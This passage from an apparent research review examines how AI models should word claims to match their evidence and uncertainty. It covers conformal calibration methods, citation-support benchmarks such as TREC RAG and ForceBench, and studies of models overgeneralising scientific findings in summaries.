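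This avoids the problem with requiring a fixed probability for each claim, because the bound applies to the whole answer, whether it contains five claims or fifty. But an answer with everything removed also satisfies the bound, and the 90% is an average over many questions, so the figure may be much lower for some topics. The method can also only keep or delete a claim such as "the medicine causes falls."

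### Vaguer answers with a guarantee

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) replaces a doubtful answer with a vaguer one. It treats a claim as the set of possible worlds in which the claim is true, so a vaguer claim is a larger set, and "I don't know" is the set of all possible answers. In the paper's example, a model is asked which US city is the largest and leans towards Los Angeles. A hedging model would say "Possibly Los Angeles". Under the paper's method, it says "a coastal city", which is true whether the user means population (New York) or area (Sitka, Alaska).

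The method has five steps:

1. Ask the model the same question 100 times and group the answers that mean the same thing.
2. Start with the most common answer and add the others in order of similarity. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, then 2019 comes before 2016, even if the model gave 2016 more often.
3. Ask a stronger model, GPT-4o, for a claim that fits every answer in the set and none of the others.
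4. Do the same for larger and larger sets, which produces a series of increasingly vague claims.
5. Use questions with known answers to decide how many of the 100 answers a set must cover to keep errors below a chosen limit.

In the third step, Jiang and colleagues present the answers as the beliefs of someone who may be mistaken. Without this framing, GPT-4o often ignored false answers.

With a probability of at least 1 − *α*, the procedure selects a setting whose average error rate is at most *ε*. For each possible setting, the researchers test the hypothesis that the error rate is higher than *ε*, and they keep the setting only if they can reject that hypothesis. This technique, called Learn-then-Test, does not assume that vaguer claims are always safer, which is useful here because GPT-4o's claim for a larger set may not cover everything that its claim for a smaller set covered. This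 guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the ones used for calibration, and it doesn't apply to any particular answer.

Jiang and colleagues tested a small model, Llama 3 8B, on real Google searches from Natural Questions and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4. Its accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range on both. The small model became more accurate on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, which scored 38%, by giving less specific answers. It answered every question and still did much better than a version that abstained when unsure. Its answers became steadily less informative as accuracy rose.

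The guarantee was weak on the harder questions. In the preprint, the error limits that Jiang and colleagues used for SimpleQA ran from 95% down to 55%, so even the strictest limit allowed more than half of the answers to be wrong. The grading was also lenient. They instructed the grader to accept "Somebody wrote it" as an answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. This makes the comparison with abstention less impressive, since answering "somebody" earns credit that "I don't know" doesn't.

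The method would not help with the sleep medicine example. Jiang and colleagues left yes-or-no questions out of their tests, and the only answer to such a question that is vaguer than "yes" is "yes or no". The method also relies on variation among the model's answers, as semantic entropy does, and that variation does not show whether the evidence comes from a trial or an observational study. To weaken "causes" to "is associated with", a model has to take into account the kind of study it is relying on.

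### Training a model to rewrite claims

Generating 100 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Jiang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B to rewrite a claim in one step, using 3,770 examples produced by the longer procedure. The model receives a claim and a required level of confidence, from "would guess" to "certain". On claims from biographies, which the training data did not include, accuracy rose with the required level. Without this training, the model did not follow the levels consistently.

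The rewriter adapts to the difficulty of the claim. In examples from the preprint by Jiang and colleagues, it did not change the founding date of the United States at any level shown. At the middle level, it sensibly weakened "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to "Miguel Díaz was born in the year 1994".

Other results were worse. At the next level, the claim was that Díaz was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which gives the reader almost no information. A claim that Carl Rackemann played 10 one-day cricket internationals became a claim that the number "is a positive integer". For one birth date, the rewriter wrote that "there is no available information". That is a new claim about the public record, which the model had not searched, rather than a weaker version of the original.

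In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) apply the same idea to long answers. The model splits its answer into single claims and states its confidence in each. If its confidence in a claim is below a threshold, it writes a series of less and less specific versions, ending with no claim at all, and keeps the most specific one that meets the threshold. It then combines the remaining claims into a new answer.

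Sometimes a small change is enough to make a false claim true. In 2023 Google's chatbot Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The first such pictures were nearly two decades older, and Google's parent company lost roughly $100 billion in market value as the mistake drew attention. Bard's claim would have been true without the words "very first."

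Across five models and two sets of questions, this method gave a better trade-off between errors and information than seven alternatives. Its trade-off score was up to 36% better than that of removing claims. Goren and colleagues measure information by how far a claim narrows the possibilities, for instance from all people to people born in London, so "somebody wrote it" would count for almost nothing. But the method relies on the model's stated confidence, so it leaves a claim unchanged when the model is overconfident about it.

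### Adjusting strength, scope and certainty together

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) starts from the evidence instead of the model's confidence. In its framework, a scientific claim has four components: a hypothesis, a strength, a boundary within which it is supposed to hold, and a modal status such as "possible", "supported" or "demonstrated". Evidence "licenses" a claim if it provides all the support that kind of claim requires. The support has several dimensions, including how direct the test was, whether anyone has replicated it, how well it identifies causes, and whether the result applies elsewhere. Since evidence has to meet every requirement, a large effect does not make up for a failure to separate cause from correlation.

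When a claim goes beyond its evidence, Li calls the shortfall "epistemic debt". Researchers can remove it by collecting more evidence or by weakening the claim. One of Li's examples is the claim that Co-Scientist, a Google system that proposes hypotheses, discovered new treatments for a form of leukemia. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that the system generated candidate drugs and that selected ones worked against tumour cells in specific laboratory cell lines. This version changes what the system found, where the result holds and how well established it is. "Co-Scientist probably discovered new treatments" would change only how well established the result is, and would still suggest that the drugs work in patients.

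A model should aim to make the strongest claim that the evidence supports, but there can be more than one, as there arguably is in the sleep-medicine case. "The medicine may cause falls in people over 65" is a hedged claim about cause. "In one study, users over 65 had 30% more falls" reports the study's result without hedging and makes no claim about cause. Neither sentence implies the other, so the evidence alone doesn't determine whether to hedge or to make a weaker claim. Li says the choice depends on the field's conventions, the audience and the report's purpose. A model can also include both sentences.

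This is a conceptual proposal without an experimental test, and it leaves each field to decide how much support a claim requires. Li offers a ladder of seven levels, from a bare hypothesis to a claim ready for practical use, but a large observational study doesn't fit neatly. The third level requires a controlled experiment, and an observational study isn't one, although it may reveal more about patients than many laboratory experiments do. Li describes the ladder as a template, so a medical version could add a level for such studies.

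### Can a weaker claim still mislead?

A weaker claim can be too vague to help. Someone who asks for the largest US city learns little from "a coastal city". "Possibly Los Angeles" is wrong, but it gives the user a name to check. One remedy is to choose the most specific claim that the evidence supports, as Goren and colleagues do. This works if that claim is still useful, such as a year of birth when the full date is doubtful. If it isn't, a hedged guess may serve the user better, as long as the guess is easy to check and acting on a wrong one would do little harm.

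A vague claim can also be false. When Jiang and colleagues asked a model where Pepi Litman was born, it wrongly answered Kyiv. The first vaguer version, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", was also wrong. The answer became correct only after the method removed "central or eastern". The middle version sounds cautious, but it contains no hedge, so on van Elswyk's theory it signals knowledge. If a weaker claim is still uncertain, the model should hedge it too.

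A weaker claim may also imply the stronger one. Li distinguishes what a sentence literally claims from what people infer from its title, framing or context, and holds that the evidence has to justify both. If a user asks whether a medicine causes falls and the model replies that people who take it fall more often, the user may take that as a yes, because the reply would otherwise seem irrelevant. A more careful user may notice that the model avoided the word "causes" and infer that nobody has established the cause. Which inference users make is an empirical question.

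The best reply to this objection is that the model can rule out the wrong inference. Li recommends stating the claim that the evidence licenses and saying which stronger claim it does not license. In the sleep-medicine case, the model could report the 30% increase and add that the study can't show whether the medicine caused it, because people who sleep badly fall more often anyway. Speakers do something similar with hedges. "I think" usually implies "I don't know", but van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle point out that "or so I think, at least" leaves open whether the speaker knows. The extra sentence is worth including in a short answer about a medicine. An answer with fifty claims would be unreadable if each had one, so the model would have to save them for likely and harmful misunderstandings.

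## How do citation tests score partial support?

Developers can use citation tests to check whether a model's wording fits its evidence when its statements cite a source. A judge, either a person or another language model, reads a statement and the passage it cites, then decides whether the passage supports the statement. The tests differ mainly in how they treat statements that a passage only partly supports.

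### From three labels to a partial label

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), one of the first large tests, had no label for partially supported claims. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims by restating or altering facts from Wikipedia, then labelled each one Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. A claim counted as supported if the selected sentences gave "strong reason to believe" it, and annotators were to err on the side of caution when in doubt. For example, Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, which makes the claim "Shakira is Canadian" unlikely but does not rule it out, because people can hold two nationalities, so the correct label was NotEnoughInfo. Claims about which Wikipedia had no information received the same label, so it did not distinguish weak evidence from none.

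These labels suited FEVER because each claim contained a single fact, and researchers still use them, for instance in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026). But AI models often write sentences with several facts, and for these Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues proposed a yes-or-no test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A statement passes if an ordinary reader would accept it with "according to" and the source's name in front. Misleading wording, missing context or a slightly changed detail is enough to fail it, and one unsupported phrase fails the whole answer.

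In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) added a label for citations that give partial support, between full support and no support. A partial citation earned credit only if the sentence's sources together supported all of it and no single source did. Suppose a sentence says that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both citations earn full credit. If the second page did not mention cholesterol, neither citation would earn credit.

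*WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) applies the partial label to the claim itself. The researchers took sentences from Wikipedia and the web pages they cite, used a language model to split each sentence into about three smaller claims, and had annotators label the smaller claims. A sentence counted as partially supported unless all its parts were supported or all were unsupported. In the development set, 54.7% of sentences were partially supported, compared with 18.2% of the smaller claims, so splitting sentences removes much, but not all, of the partial support. These figures do not describe Wikipedia as a whole, because the researchers had filtered out the easiest cases. Researchers comparing two texts normally use labels under which partly supported and unsupported claims would both be "neutral", which is little help to someone checking a fact.

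### The TREC support evaluation

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation backed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), turned the three labels into a score. Since 2024 it has tested systems that search a large collection of web passages and write an answer, citing passages for each sentence. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, define the labels and their weights:

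- Full support (1): the cited passage backs all the information in the sentence.
- Partial support (0.5): the passage backs some of the information but not the rest.
- No support (0): the passage backs none of it. A sentence without a citation also gets this label.

The weights feed into two scores:

- weighted precision = total weight ÷ number of citations judged
- weighted recall = total weight ÷ number of sentences in the answer

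Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first has partial support, the second has full support and the third has no citation. The total weight is 1.5. Precision divides this by the two sentences with citations, giving 0.75, and recall divides it by all three sentences, giving 0.5. Bad citations lower precision, and sentences without citations lower recall. To save money, the judges checked only the first passage cited for each sentence, so the sentence about cycling would have received half a mark even though its two sources together support all of it.

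In 2024, Thakur and colleagues compared human judges with GPT-4o on answers from 45 systems. For 22 queries, NIST's assessors made 6,742 judgments from scratch and chose the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time. For another 14 queries, they made 4,165 judgments when they could see GPT-4o's label, and they chose the same label 72% of the time. The second figure is harder to interpret because people who see a suggested label may tend to accept it.

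Given how often each judge used each label, the judges would have agreed about 34% of the time by chance in the from-scratch condition. The published counts also show where they disagreed most.

| Label | Share of assessors' labels | Share of GPT-4o's labels | When GPT-4o chose it, the assessor agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% | 66% of the time |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% | 33% of the time |
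| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% | 76% of the time |

To find out who was right, Thakur and colleagues gave another person 537 of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the original assessors. In the from-scratch condition, this judge sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. They took this as a sign that models can be a reliable alternative to human judges. But across the 537 cases, the original assessors most often chose "no support", GPT-4o chose "partial support" about half the time, and the new judge chose "full support" half the time. The result is at least as good evidence that careful readers apply the labels differently. There were also clear mistakes, as when assessors overlooked supporting text in the middle of a passage, or when GPT-4o sometimes chose "partial support" for a passage that merely covered a similar theme.

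The two kinds of judge still ranked the 45 systems in a similar order (Kendall's τ was above 0.79, where 1 means identical rankings), presumably because many errors on single sentences cancel out. GPT-4o's labels are therefore good enough for comparing systems. But the 56% matters more for an honesty rule, which applies to individual statements.

In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) kept the labels, the weights and the practice of checking only one passage per sentence. They replaced the short queries with longer descriptions of what a user wants to know, and used OpenAI's downloadable model GPT-OSS 120B as the automatic judge. NIST's assessors judged the answers to 17 of the queries by hand. The automatic and human rankings again matched well, but Upadhyay and colleagues do not report how often the two judges chose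 the same label.

The model scored almost every system higher than the assessors did. It gave the top system a weighted precision of 0.95, compared with the assessors' 0.84. Another system rose from 0.49 to 0.80, and from 17th to 6th on weighted recall. If TREC had required a precision of at least 0.7, seven systems would have passed on the assessors' scores and 15 on the model's. A developer who uses a model to enforce a minimum score should therefore first check that score against human judgments.

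A high support score also doesn't make an answer useful. The system that had the highest support score fully covered only 6% of the facts that assessors considered vital, the lowest figure among the 20 systems they scored for coverage by hand.

### What the half mark hides

Suppose an answer contains four cited sentences: one fully supported, two partly supported and one unsupported. Its weighted precision is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/4, or 0.5. An answer with two fully supported sentences and two unsupported ones also scores 0.5, as does one with four partly supported sentences. But the second answer needs two sentences removed, while the third needs all four rewritten. Evaluators could easily show this difference by publishing the share of each label alongside the average.

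A harder problem to fix is that "partial" covers different faults. Citing the invented sleep-medicine study, a model might write "Users had 30% more falls, most of them at night" or "The medicine causes 30% more falls". Under TREC's definitions, a judge would probably give both sentences half a mark. The first becomes accurate if the model deletes the last five words, which the study did not support. Deletion can't fix the second, because the unsupported part is the verb "causes", and a reader who believes it may stop taking a harmless medicine.

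One example from the 2024 track has the same flaw. A system wrote that Taylor Swift's relationship with John Mayer was reportedly strained by their age difference and his reputation. The cited passage gave their ages and called Mayer a playboy, but did not say that either had strained the relationship. The assessor and GPT-4o both chose "partial support".

Other tests define partial support differently. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) labels an answer partially supported if it is correct but leaves out part of a reference answer. Every claim in such an answer can be true and well sourced, so it could get full marks under TREC's definitions. Rates of partial support from different tests are therefore comparable only if the tests define the label the same way.

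Half marks also affect what a system gains by overclaiming, because a partly supported sentence raises an average below 0.5 and lowers one above it. In 2025, NIST's assessors gave about two-thirds of the systems a weighted precision below 0.5. Any of these systems would have scored higher by adding a sentence that presented a correlation as a cause than by leaving it out. Correcting the sentence would have raised the score further, since it would have earned a full mark instead of half.

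### ForceBench: can judges detect an inflated claim?

In *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ForceBench to test whether judges notice when a claim is stronger than its source. Each item has a passage, a claim that the passage supports as worded, and a second claim that is stronger in one respect. The claim pairs cover five dimensions of claim strength, which Wang and colleagues call "force".

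| Dimension | Claim the passage supports | Inflated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Taking sodium valproate in pregnancy is associated with up to a 40% risk of developmental disorders in the child | It results in up to a 40% risk |
| Modality (certainty) | Some evidence suggests men may have been more susceptible to the plague of 1361–1362 | Men were more susceptible |
| Scope | In a trial, one drug was not superior to another for children with prolonged convulsive seizures | It was not superior for patients with such seizures |
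| Time | As of 2019, New Jersey had nine casinos | It currently has nine |
| Number | Each Ebola case typically leads to around 1.5 to 2.0 new ones | Each case leads to 2.0 |

The passages come from existing collections of cited answers. Two research assistants independently reviewed 433 candidate pairs, judging claims only against the passage and ignoring whether they were true. The inflated claim about valproate therefore counts as inflated even if other studies have established the cause. The reviewers rejected pairs in which the stronger claim changed the subject, added an unrelated fact or was supported by the passage. After they settled their disagreements, 283 pairs remained. Wang and colleagues then trimmed the dimensions with too many pairs and used 198 in the main test, about 40 for each dimension.

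A judge scores the two claims in a pair separately. The main measure is the monotonicity violation rate, or MVR:

MVR = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[*s*(inflated) ≥ *s*(supported)]

Here *N* is the number of pairs and *s* is the score the judge gives a claim. The bracketed term is 1 if the inflated claim scores at least as high as the supported one, and 0 otherwise. The MVR is therefore the share of pairs in which the judge does not score the supported claim higher.

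Suppose a judge scores three pairs of claims as (1, 0.5), (1, 1) and (0, 0), with the supported claim's score first. The first pair is a success and the other two are failures, so the MVR is 2/3. In the second pair, the judge accepted the overclaim. In the third, it rejected both claims, which is cautious but doesn't help a developer decide which wording to keep. Refusals and unreadable replies also count as failures.

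Wang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash in May 2026. They first used an ordinary prompt, which asks whether the passage supports the claim and offers five labels. "Fully supported" scores 1, "partially supported" scores 0.5, and the labels for unsupported, contradicted and irrelevant claims score 0. The models failed on 374 of 792 judgments of a pair, or 47.2%, which is better than the 72% expected from choosing labels at random. But a program that only counted the words a claim shared with its passage failed on just 32.8%. This comparison somewhat favors the program, because word counts seldom produce ties and the average gap between its two scores was tiny.

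With a second prompt, the judge had to identify the strongest claim the passage warrants and decide whether the given claim goes beyond it. The prompt also named the five dimensions. The failure rate fell to 24.5%.

That prompt described the same differences that Wang and colleagues had built into the pairs, so they ran two controls. In the first, they asked the judge whether the passage supports the claim exactly as worded, without naming any dimensions. In the second, they kept the new labels but told the judge to focus on irrelevant criteria, such as fluency, citation placement and the source's authority.

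| Prompt | Failures (MVR) | Average gap between the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support question | 47.2% | 0.333 |
| Claim strength, five dimensions named | 24.5% | 0.754 |
| Claim strength, no dimensions named | 24.5% | 0.753 |
| Irrelevant criteria | 50.9% | 0.480 |

Naming the dimensions did not change the failure rate, and replacing them with irrelevant criteria removed the improvement. The improvement therefore seems to come from asking about the strength of the wording. The gaps are harder to compare because only the ordinary prompt allowed half marks.

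The ordinary prompt also offered a "partially supported" label, so a judge could have passed by giving that label to the inflated claim and "fully supported" to the supported one. In nearly half the cases, the models did not separate the claims in this way or any other. Adding a partial label to a test therefore does not guarantee that judges will use it for overclaims.

Wang and colleagues built ForceBench as a stress test, using passages with explicit limits such as "may" or "as of 2019". The 47.2% therefore doesn't measure how often judges err on ordinary text or how often models overstate their sources. Each pair differs in only one respect, whereas a real answer may overstate several things at once and contain ordinary errors too. The test is in English, was run once per prompt, and doesn't cover source quality or claims that draw on several sources.

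Results also varied by dimension. With the ordinary prompt, the models did best on relation, probably because a change from "associated with" to "causes" is easy to see. They did worse on certainty, dates and numbers. An automatic check on answers about medicines might therefore catch a false causal claim but miss an answer that replaces a dosage range with a single figure.

### Would a yes-or-no standard be better?

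Many evaluators give no credit for partial support. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) follows two established protocols, ALCE and LongBench-Cite, that treat partial support as no support. Rashkin and colleagues found that yes-or-no questions make the task much simpler for annotators, though they accept that some uses need finer measures. A yes-or-no standard is also easier to enforce, because a developer can require that a source fully support every cited claim, whereas a score of 0.5 leaves people to argue about whether anything went wrong. Under this standard, a model would also get no credit for making a causal claim when its source reports only a correlation.

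Fewer labels should also mean fewer disputes, and some data support this. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two annotators agreed on 91 of 100 claims when they used four verdicts, and on 94 when they judged only whether each claim was supported. Merging labels cannot reduce raw agreement, so a better measure is Cohen's κ, which is 0 if judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Here κ rose from 0.74 to 0.81. The TREC data from 2024 show a larger gain. If "partial" counts as a failure, agreement between the assessors and GPT-4o in the from-scratch condition rises from 56% to about 74%, and κ rises from about 0.33 to 0.47.

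The gain depends on where the line between pass and fail is. If "partial" counts as a pass in the same TREC data, agreement is about 75%, but κ is only 0.37. In *SimInter* (2026), three annotators labelled 105 claims, and the most common disagreement was between "supported" and "partially supported". With those two labels merged, all three annotators agreed on 85.7% of claims. But one annotator had called 68.6% of the claims supported and another only 24.8%. If "supported" alone had counted as a pass, those two would have disagreed on at least 43.8% of the claims. An honesty rule would need this stricter standard, which relies on the distinction these annotators disagreed about most.

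Judges sometimes disagree even when they have only two choices. Two annotators in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) agreed on 77.8% of claims when they checked them against web pages (κ = 0.50) and on 82.1% when they used Wikipedia (κ = 0.64). In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a model agreed only 69% of the time on whether sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the model passed a claim that the researchers had failed. Agreement rose to 75% without one system's claims, which the researchers often found confusing.

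Judges using three labels can agree closely under good conditions. *Verifiable by Construction* compared labels from two annotators and a model on 70 clinical claims, each with a verbatim quote. Every pair of judges agreed on 89% to 91% of the claims, with κ above 0.8. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, two new annotators relabelled 50 claims with FEVER-style labels, and both matched the original label on 94% of them. Neither study required the judges to search for the relevant text. Clear claims and short passages may therefore affect agreement as much as the number of labels does.

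Under a strict standard, a sentence with nine supported facts and one unsupported detail fails just as a fabricated sentence does. Rashkin and colleagues applied their test to whole summaries of news articles. Of the journalists' own summaries that annotators could understand, only 54% passed. Splitting answers into small claims before judging them, as Kamoi and colleagues did, removes much of this unfairness, because a failed claim then usually has a single fault and the rest of the answer keeps its credit.

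On balance, the evidence favours judging each small claim yes or no, provided the question is whether the source supports the claim as worded. The claim-strength prompts in ForceBench worked this way, with no half mark, and judges failed about half as often as they did with the ordinary prompt. The reason a claim fails is worth recording separately, because the writer needs to know whether to delete a detail, restore a "may" or replace "causes".

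Those reasons should probably remain advice to the writer and not affect the verdict. *GANDR* (2026), a study of legal citations, compared an automatic checker with two annotators who had legal training. About 80% of the claims the checker flagged needed attention, and it caught 87.5% of all the claims that needed it. But when it labeled claims "supported", "partial", "unsupported" or "miscited", it matched the annotators only 45.8% of the time. The checker and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked support but disagreed about why.

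Claims that something does not exist are hard to score under any of these standards, as GANDR acknowledges, because there may be no source to cite. In the sleep-medicine case, one of the most useful things a model could tell the user is that nobody has run a randomized trial. If no review of the research has made that point, the model can cite only a search that found nothing, and a strict judge would have to fail the claim.

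## Do models' words match their evidence and their uncertainty?

A model's wording can fail to match its evidence, its own confidence, or both. Suppose a model has read only the observational study of the sleep medicine and, whenever someone asks, answers "The medicine causes falls". That wording matches the model's confidence, since its answer never varies, but overstates the evidence. A second model has read ten good trials that all found extra falls, yet its answers vary from one attempt to the next. It says "It might cause falls", which matches its confidence but understates the evidence.

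Researchers test separately whether a model's words match its evidence and whether they match its confidence. The first test requires a source text, and the second requires repeated answers to the same question or access to the model's internal probabilities.

### Clinical claims with quotes attached

*Verifiable by Construction*, the September 2026 study of clinical quotes, tested 14 models from six companies on 222 questions. All the models received the same sections of four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and were instructed to follow each clinical claim with a passage copied word for word. Another model then judged whether the quotes alone supported the claim. They fully supported 33.8% of the claims that Kimi K3 gave quotes for and 79.0% of those from GPT-5 mini, with the other 12 models in between. Most of the remaining claims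 had partial support.

The researchers sorted the shortfalls into four faults. Added up across the 14 models, the counts are:

| Fault | Claims | Share of shortfalls |
|---|---|---|
| The claim adds a detail that the quote lacks | 2,725 | 86.6% |
| The claim strengthens a recommendation, for instance from "should" to "must" | 293 | 9.3% |
| The claim covers more people, for instance all patients instead of those with diabetes | 115 | 3.7% |
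| The claim turns an association into a cause | 12 | 0.4% |

In one typical addition, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to prevent preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quote mentioned the dose and the purpose but not the starting week.

Most additions had support elsewhere in the guidelines. When a model searched everything the answering model had read, the share of Kimi K3's claims with full support rose from 33.1% to 88.4%, and GPT-5 mini's rose from 78.3% to 92.8%. The gap between them shrank from 45 percentage points to about four, so the large differences between models came mostly from how well they quoted. This is partly because some models write longer sentences, which need more evidence, but Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had lower support than GPT-5.4 even for sentences of similar length.

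The other three faults are closer to what people usually mean by overclaiming. They affected 420 of 7,049 quoted claims, or 6%, ranging from 2.4% for GPT-5.4 mini to 11.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The true figure may be higher because each claim received only one fault, so a sentence with both an extra detail and a stronger verb may have counted only as an addition. The judge also answered an ordinary question about support, and ForceBench found that judges often miss inflated wording when asked that kind of question.

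The conditions were also unusually favourable. The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o mini, generate the questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines should have contained the answers. The guidelines' wording also shows how strongly a treatment is recommended, so a model that copies "should" gets the strength right without judging any evidence. The near absence of false causal claims is probably due to the material as well, because guidelines consist mostly of advice and seldom include bare correlations.

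### Summaries that drop the limits

A model has more chances to overstate when it summarises a research paper, because the findings apply to a particular sample, dose and period. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts, half of them medical, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles.

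Peters and Chin-Yee counted a text as "generalised" if its statement of the results did at least one of three things:

- described a whole category without a number, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- used the present tense, which extends a result beyond the people in the study
- recommended an action

They then compared each summary with the original. For example, one trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. The summary left out the doses and the period, and it called the drug safe although the original conclusion did not mention safety.

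Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. The summaries had many more:

| Summaries by | With a simple request | When told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
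| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely in every model that received both requests except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and roughly doubled the odds overall. Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether the instruction works like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, reduced the odds. They were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

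The Claude models did best, and their summaries did not differ from the abstracts by a statistically significant amount. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the number of generalised conclusions from 20 to 40, an increase that only just missed significance.

Some of these changes are harmless. One original said weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed only the tense, to "is associated", and this counted as an overgeneralisation. In another case, a study found that an operation on leg veins was safe and that surgeons could perform it successfully in patients with no conventional surgical options. DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option", which could change what a doctor recommends. The published rates combine both kinds of change, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a summary would mislead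 someone.

The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and the evidence about later ones is only indirect. *Generics in science communication* (2026) asked laypeople, scientists and models including ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate scientific conclusions. The models gave higher ratings than both groups of people did, including to generic claims such as the one about parental warmth. ChatGPT-5 also preferred generic wording for reporting results, while the human respondents clearly disliked it. A model with these preferences would probably still leave the limits of findings out of its summaries.

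DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified a high rating by citing related findings or a scientific consensus. If many studies support a general claim, a model can reasonably use them to make that claim, even if the study at hand covered only 200 people. But a user who asked for a summary of that study would wrongly think that it had established the general claim. The model should make the broader claim separately and say that it rests on other research.

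### People overstate too

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with specialists who write short summaries of medical articles for NEJM Journal Watch. The specialists' summaries did not generalise significantly more than the articles did. For GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek combined, the odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times those for the human summaries of the same articles. The specialists were writing for other doctors, though, and a university press office might have generalised more.

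Scientists writing about their own work have more reason to exaggerate. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a system to measure overstatement, which they define as wording stronger than the methods and results in the same paper justify. They took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences. Eight language models gathered the relevant text, figures and tables and scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated).

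The models also rescored the claims with access to a peer review. This raised 51% of the scores and lowered 33%, but the average rise was only 0.028. The reviews made the models slightly more critical but didn't change which claims they generally rated as exaggerated.

James and colleagues checked the scores against ratings of 30 claims by two people with doctoral-level training. Agreement was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable for a matter of degree, but 30 claims is a small sample, and the scores still come from models, which may miss the same inflated wording that citation judges do. The papers were also unusual, because James and colleagues kept only those that every reviewer had given the same overall score. The scores are therefore more useful for finding claims to recheck than for estimating how often scientists exaggerate.

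Exaggeration in papers matters for language models because models learn from papers and summarise them. A model that can't get past a paywall may have only the abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* tested one possible consequence.

That 2026 study had a model rate how strongly papers stated their main result. In some fields, it rated the abstract's statement as stronger than the one in the discussion section, where scientists usually describe the limits of their work. The study used one model and a few journals from a single publisher, so results may differ for other fields and models.

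A summary can thus be faithful to its source and still be worded more strongly than the evidence supports. The abstract by Min and colleagues, for example, uses causal wording that their survey could not justify. A model that repeated the abstract word for word would do well on a test of faithful summarising, but it would also pass on an unsupported causal claim. To avoid this, the model needs to check the study's design and weaken the verb if necessary.

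### Can a model tell strong evidence from weak?

A model can adjust its wording to the strength of the evidence only if something in the model tracks that strength. Tayebi Arasteh looked for such a signal both in what models say when asked and in their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

The study collected 45,134 short clinical claims from six public sources. Of these, 20,611 had an evidence grade, which Tayebi Arasteh converted to a common scale of high, moderate, low and very low. The 22 models had between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. Twelve were general models, six had extra medical training, and four were trained in step-by-step reasoning.

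For each model, Tayebi Arasteh trained a simple classifier to predict a claim's grade from the model's activations, then tested it on 3,093 new claims. The main measure was the AUROC, which for a given grade is the probability, in percent, that the classifier scores a random claim with that grade higher than a random claim with another grade. Guessing would score 50 and perfect sorting 100. Averaged over the four grades, the median model scored 71.8, and all 22 models scored between 69.5 and 75.7. When Tayebi Arasteh shuffled the grades before training, the median fell to 44.8.

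The models did far worse when asked to grade the claims themselves.

| | Grade read from activations | Grade the model states, no examples | Grade the model states, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grades (chance is 25%) | 47% | 22% | 22% |
| Rank correlation with the true grade | 0.34 | −0.03 | 0.08 |

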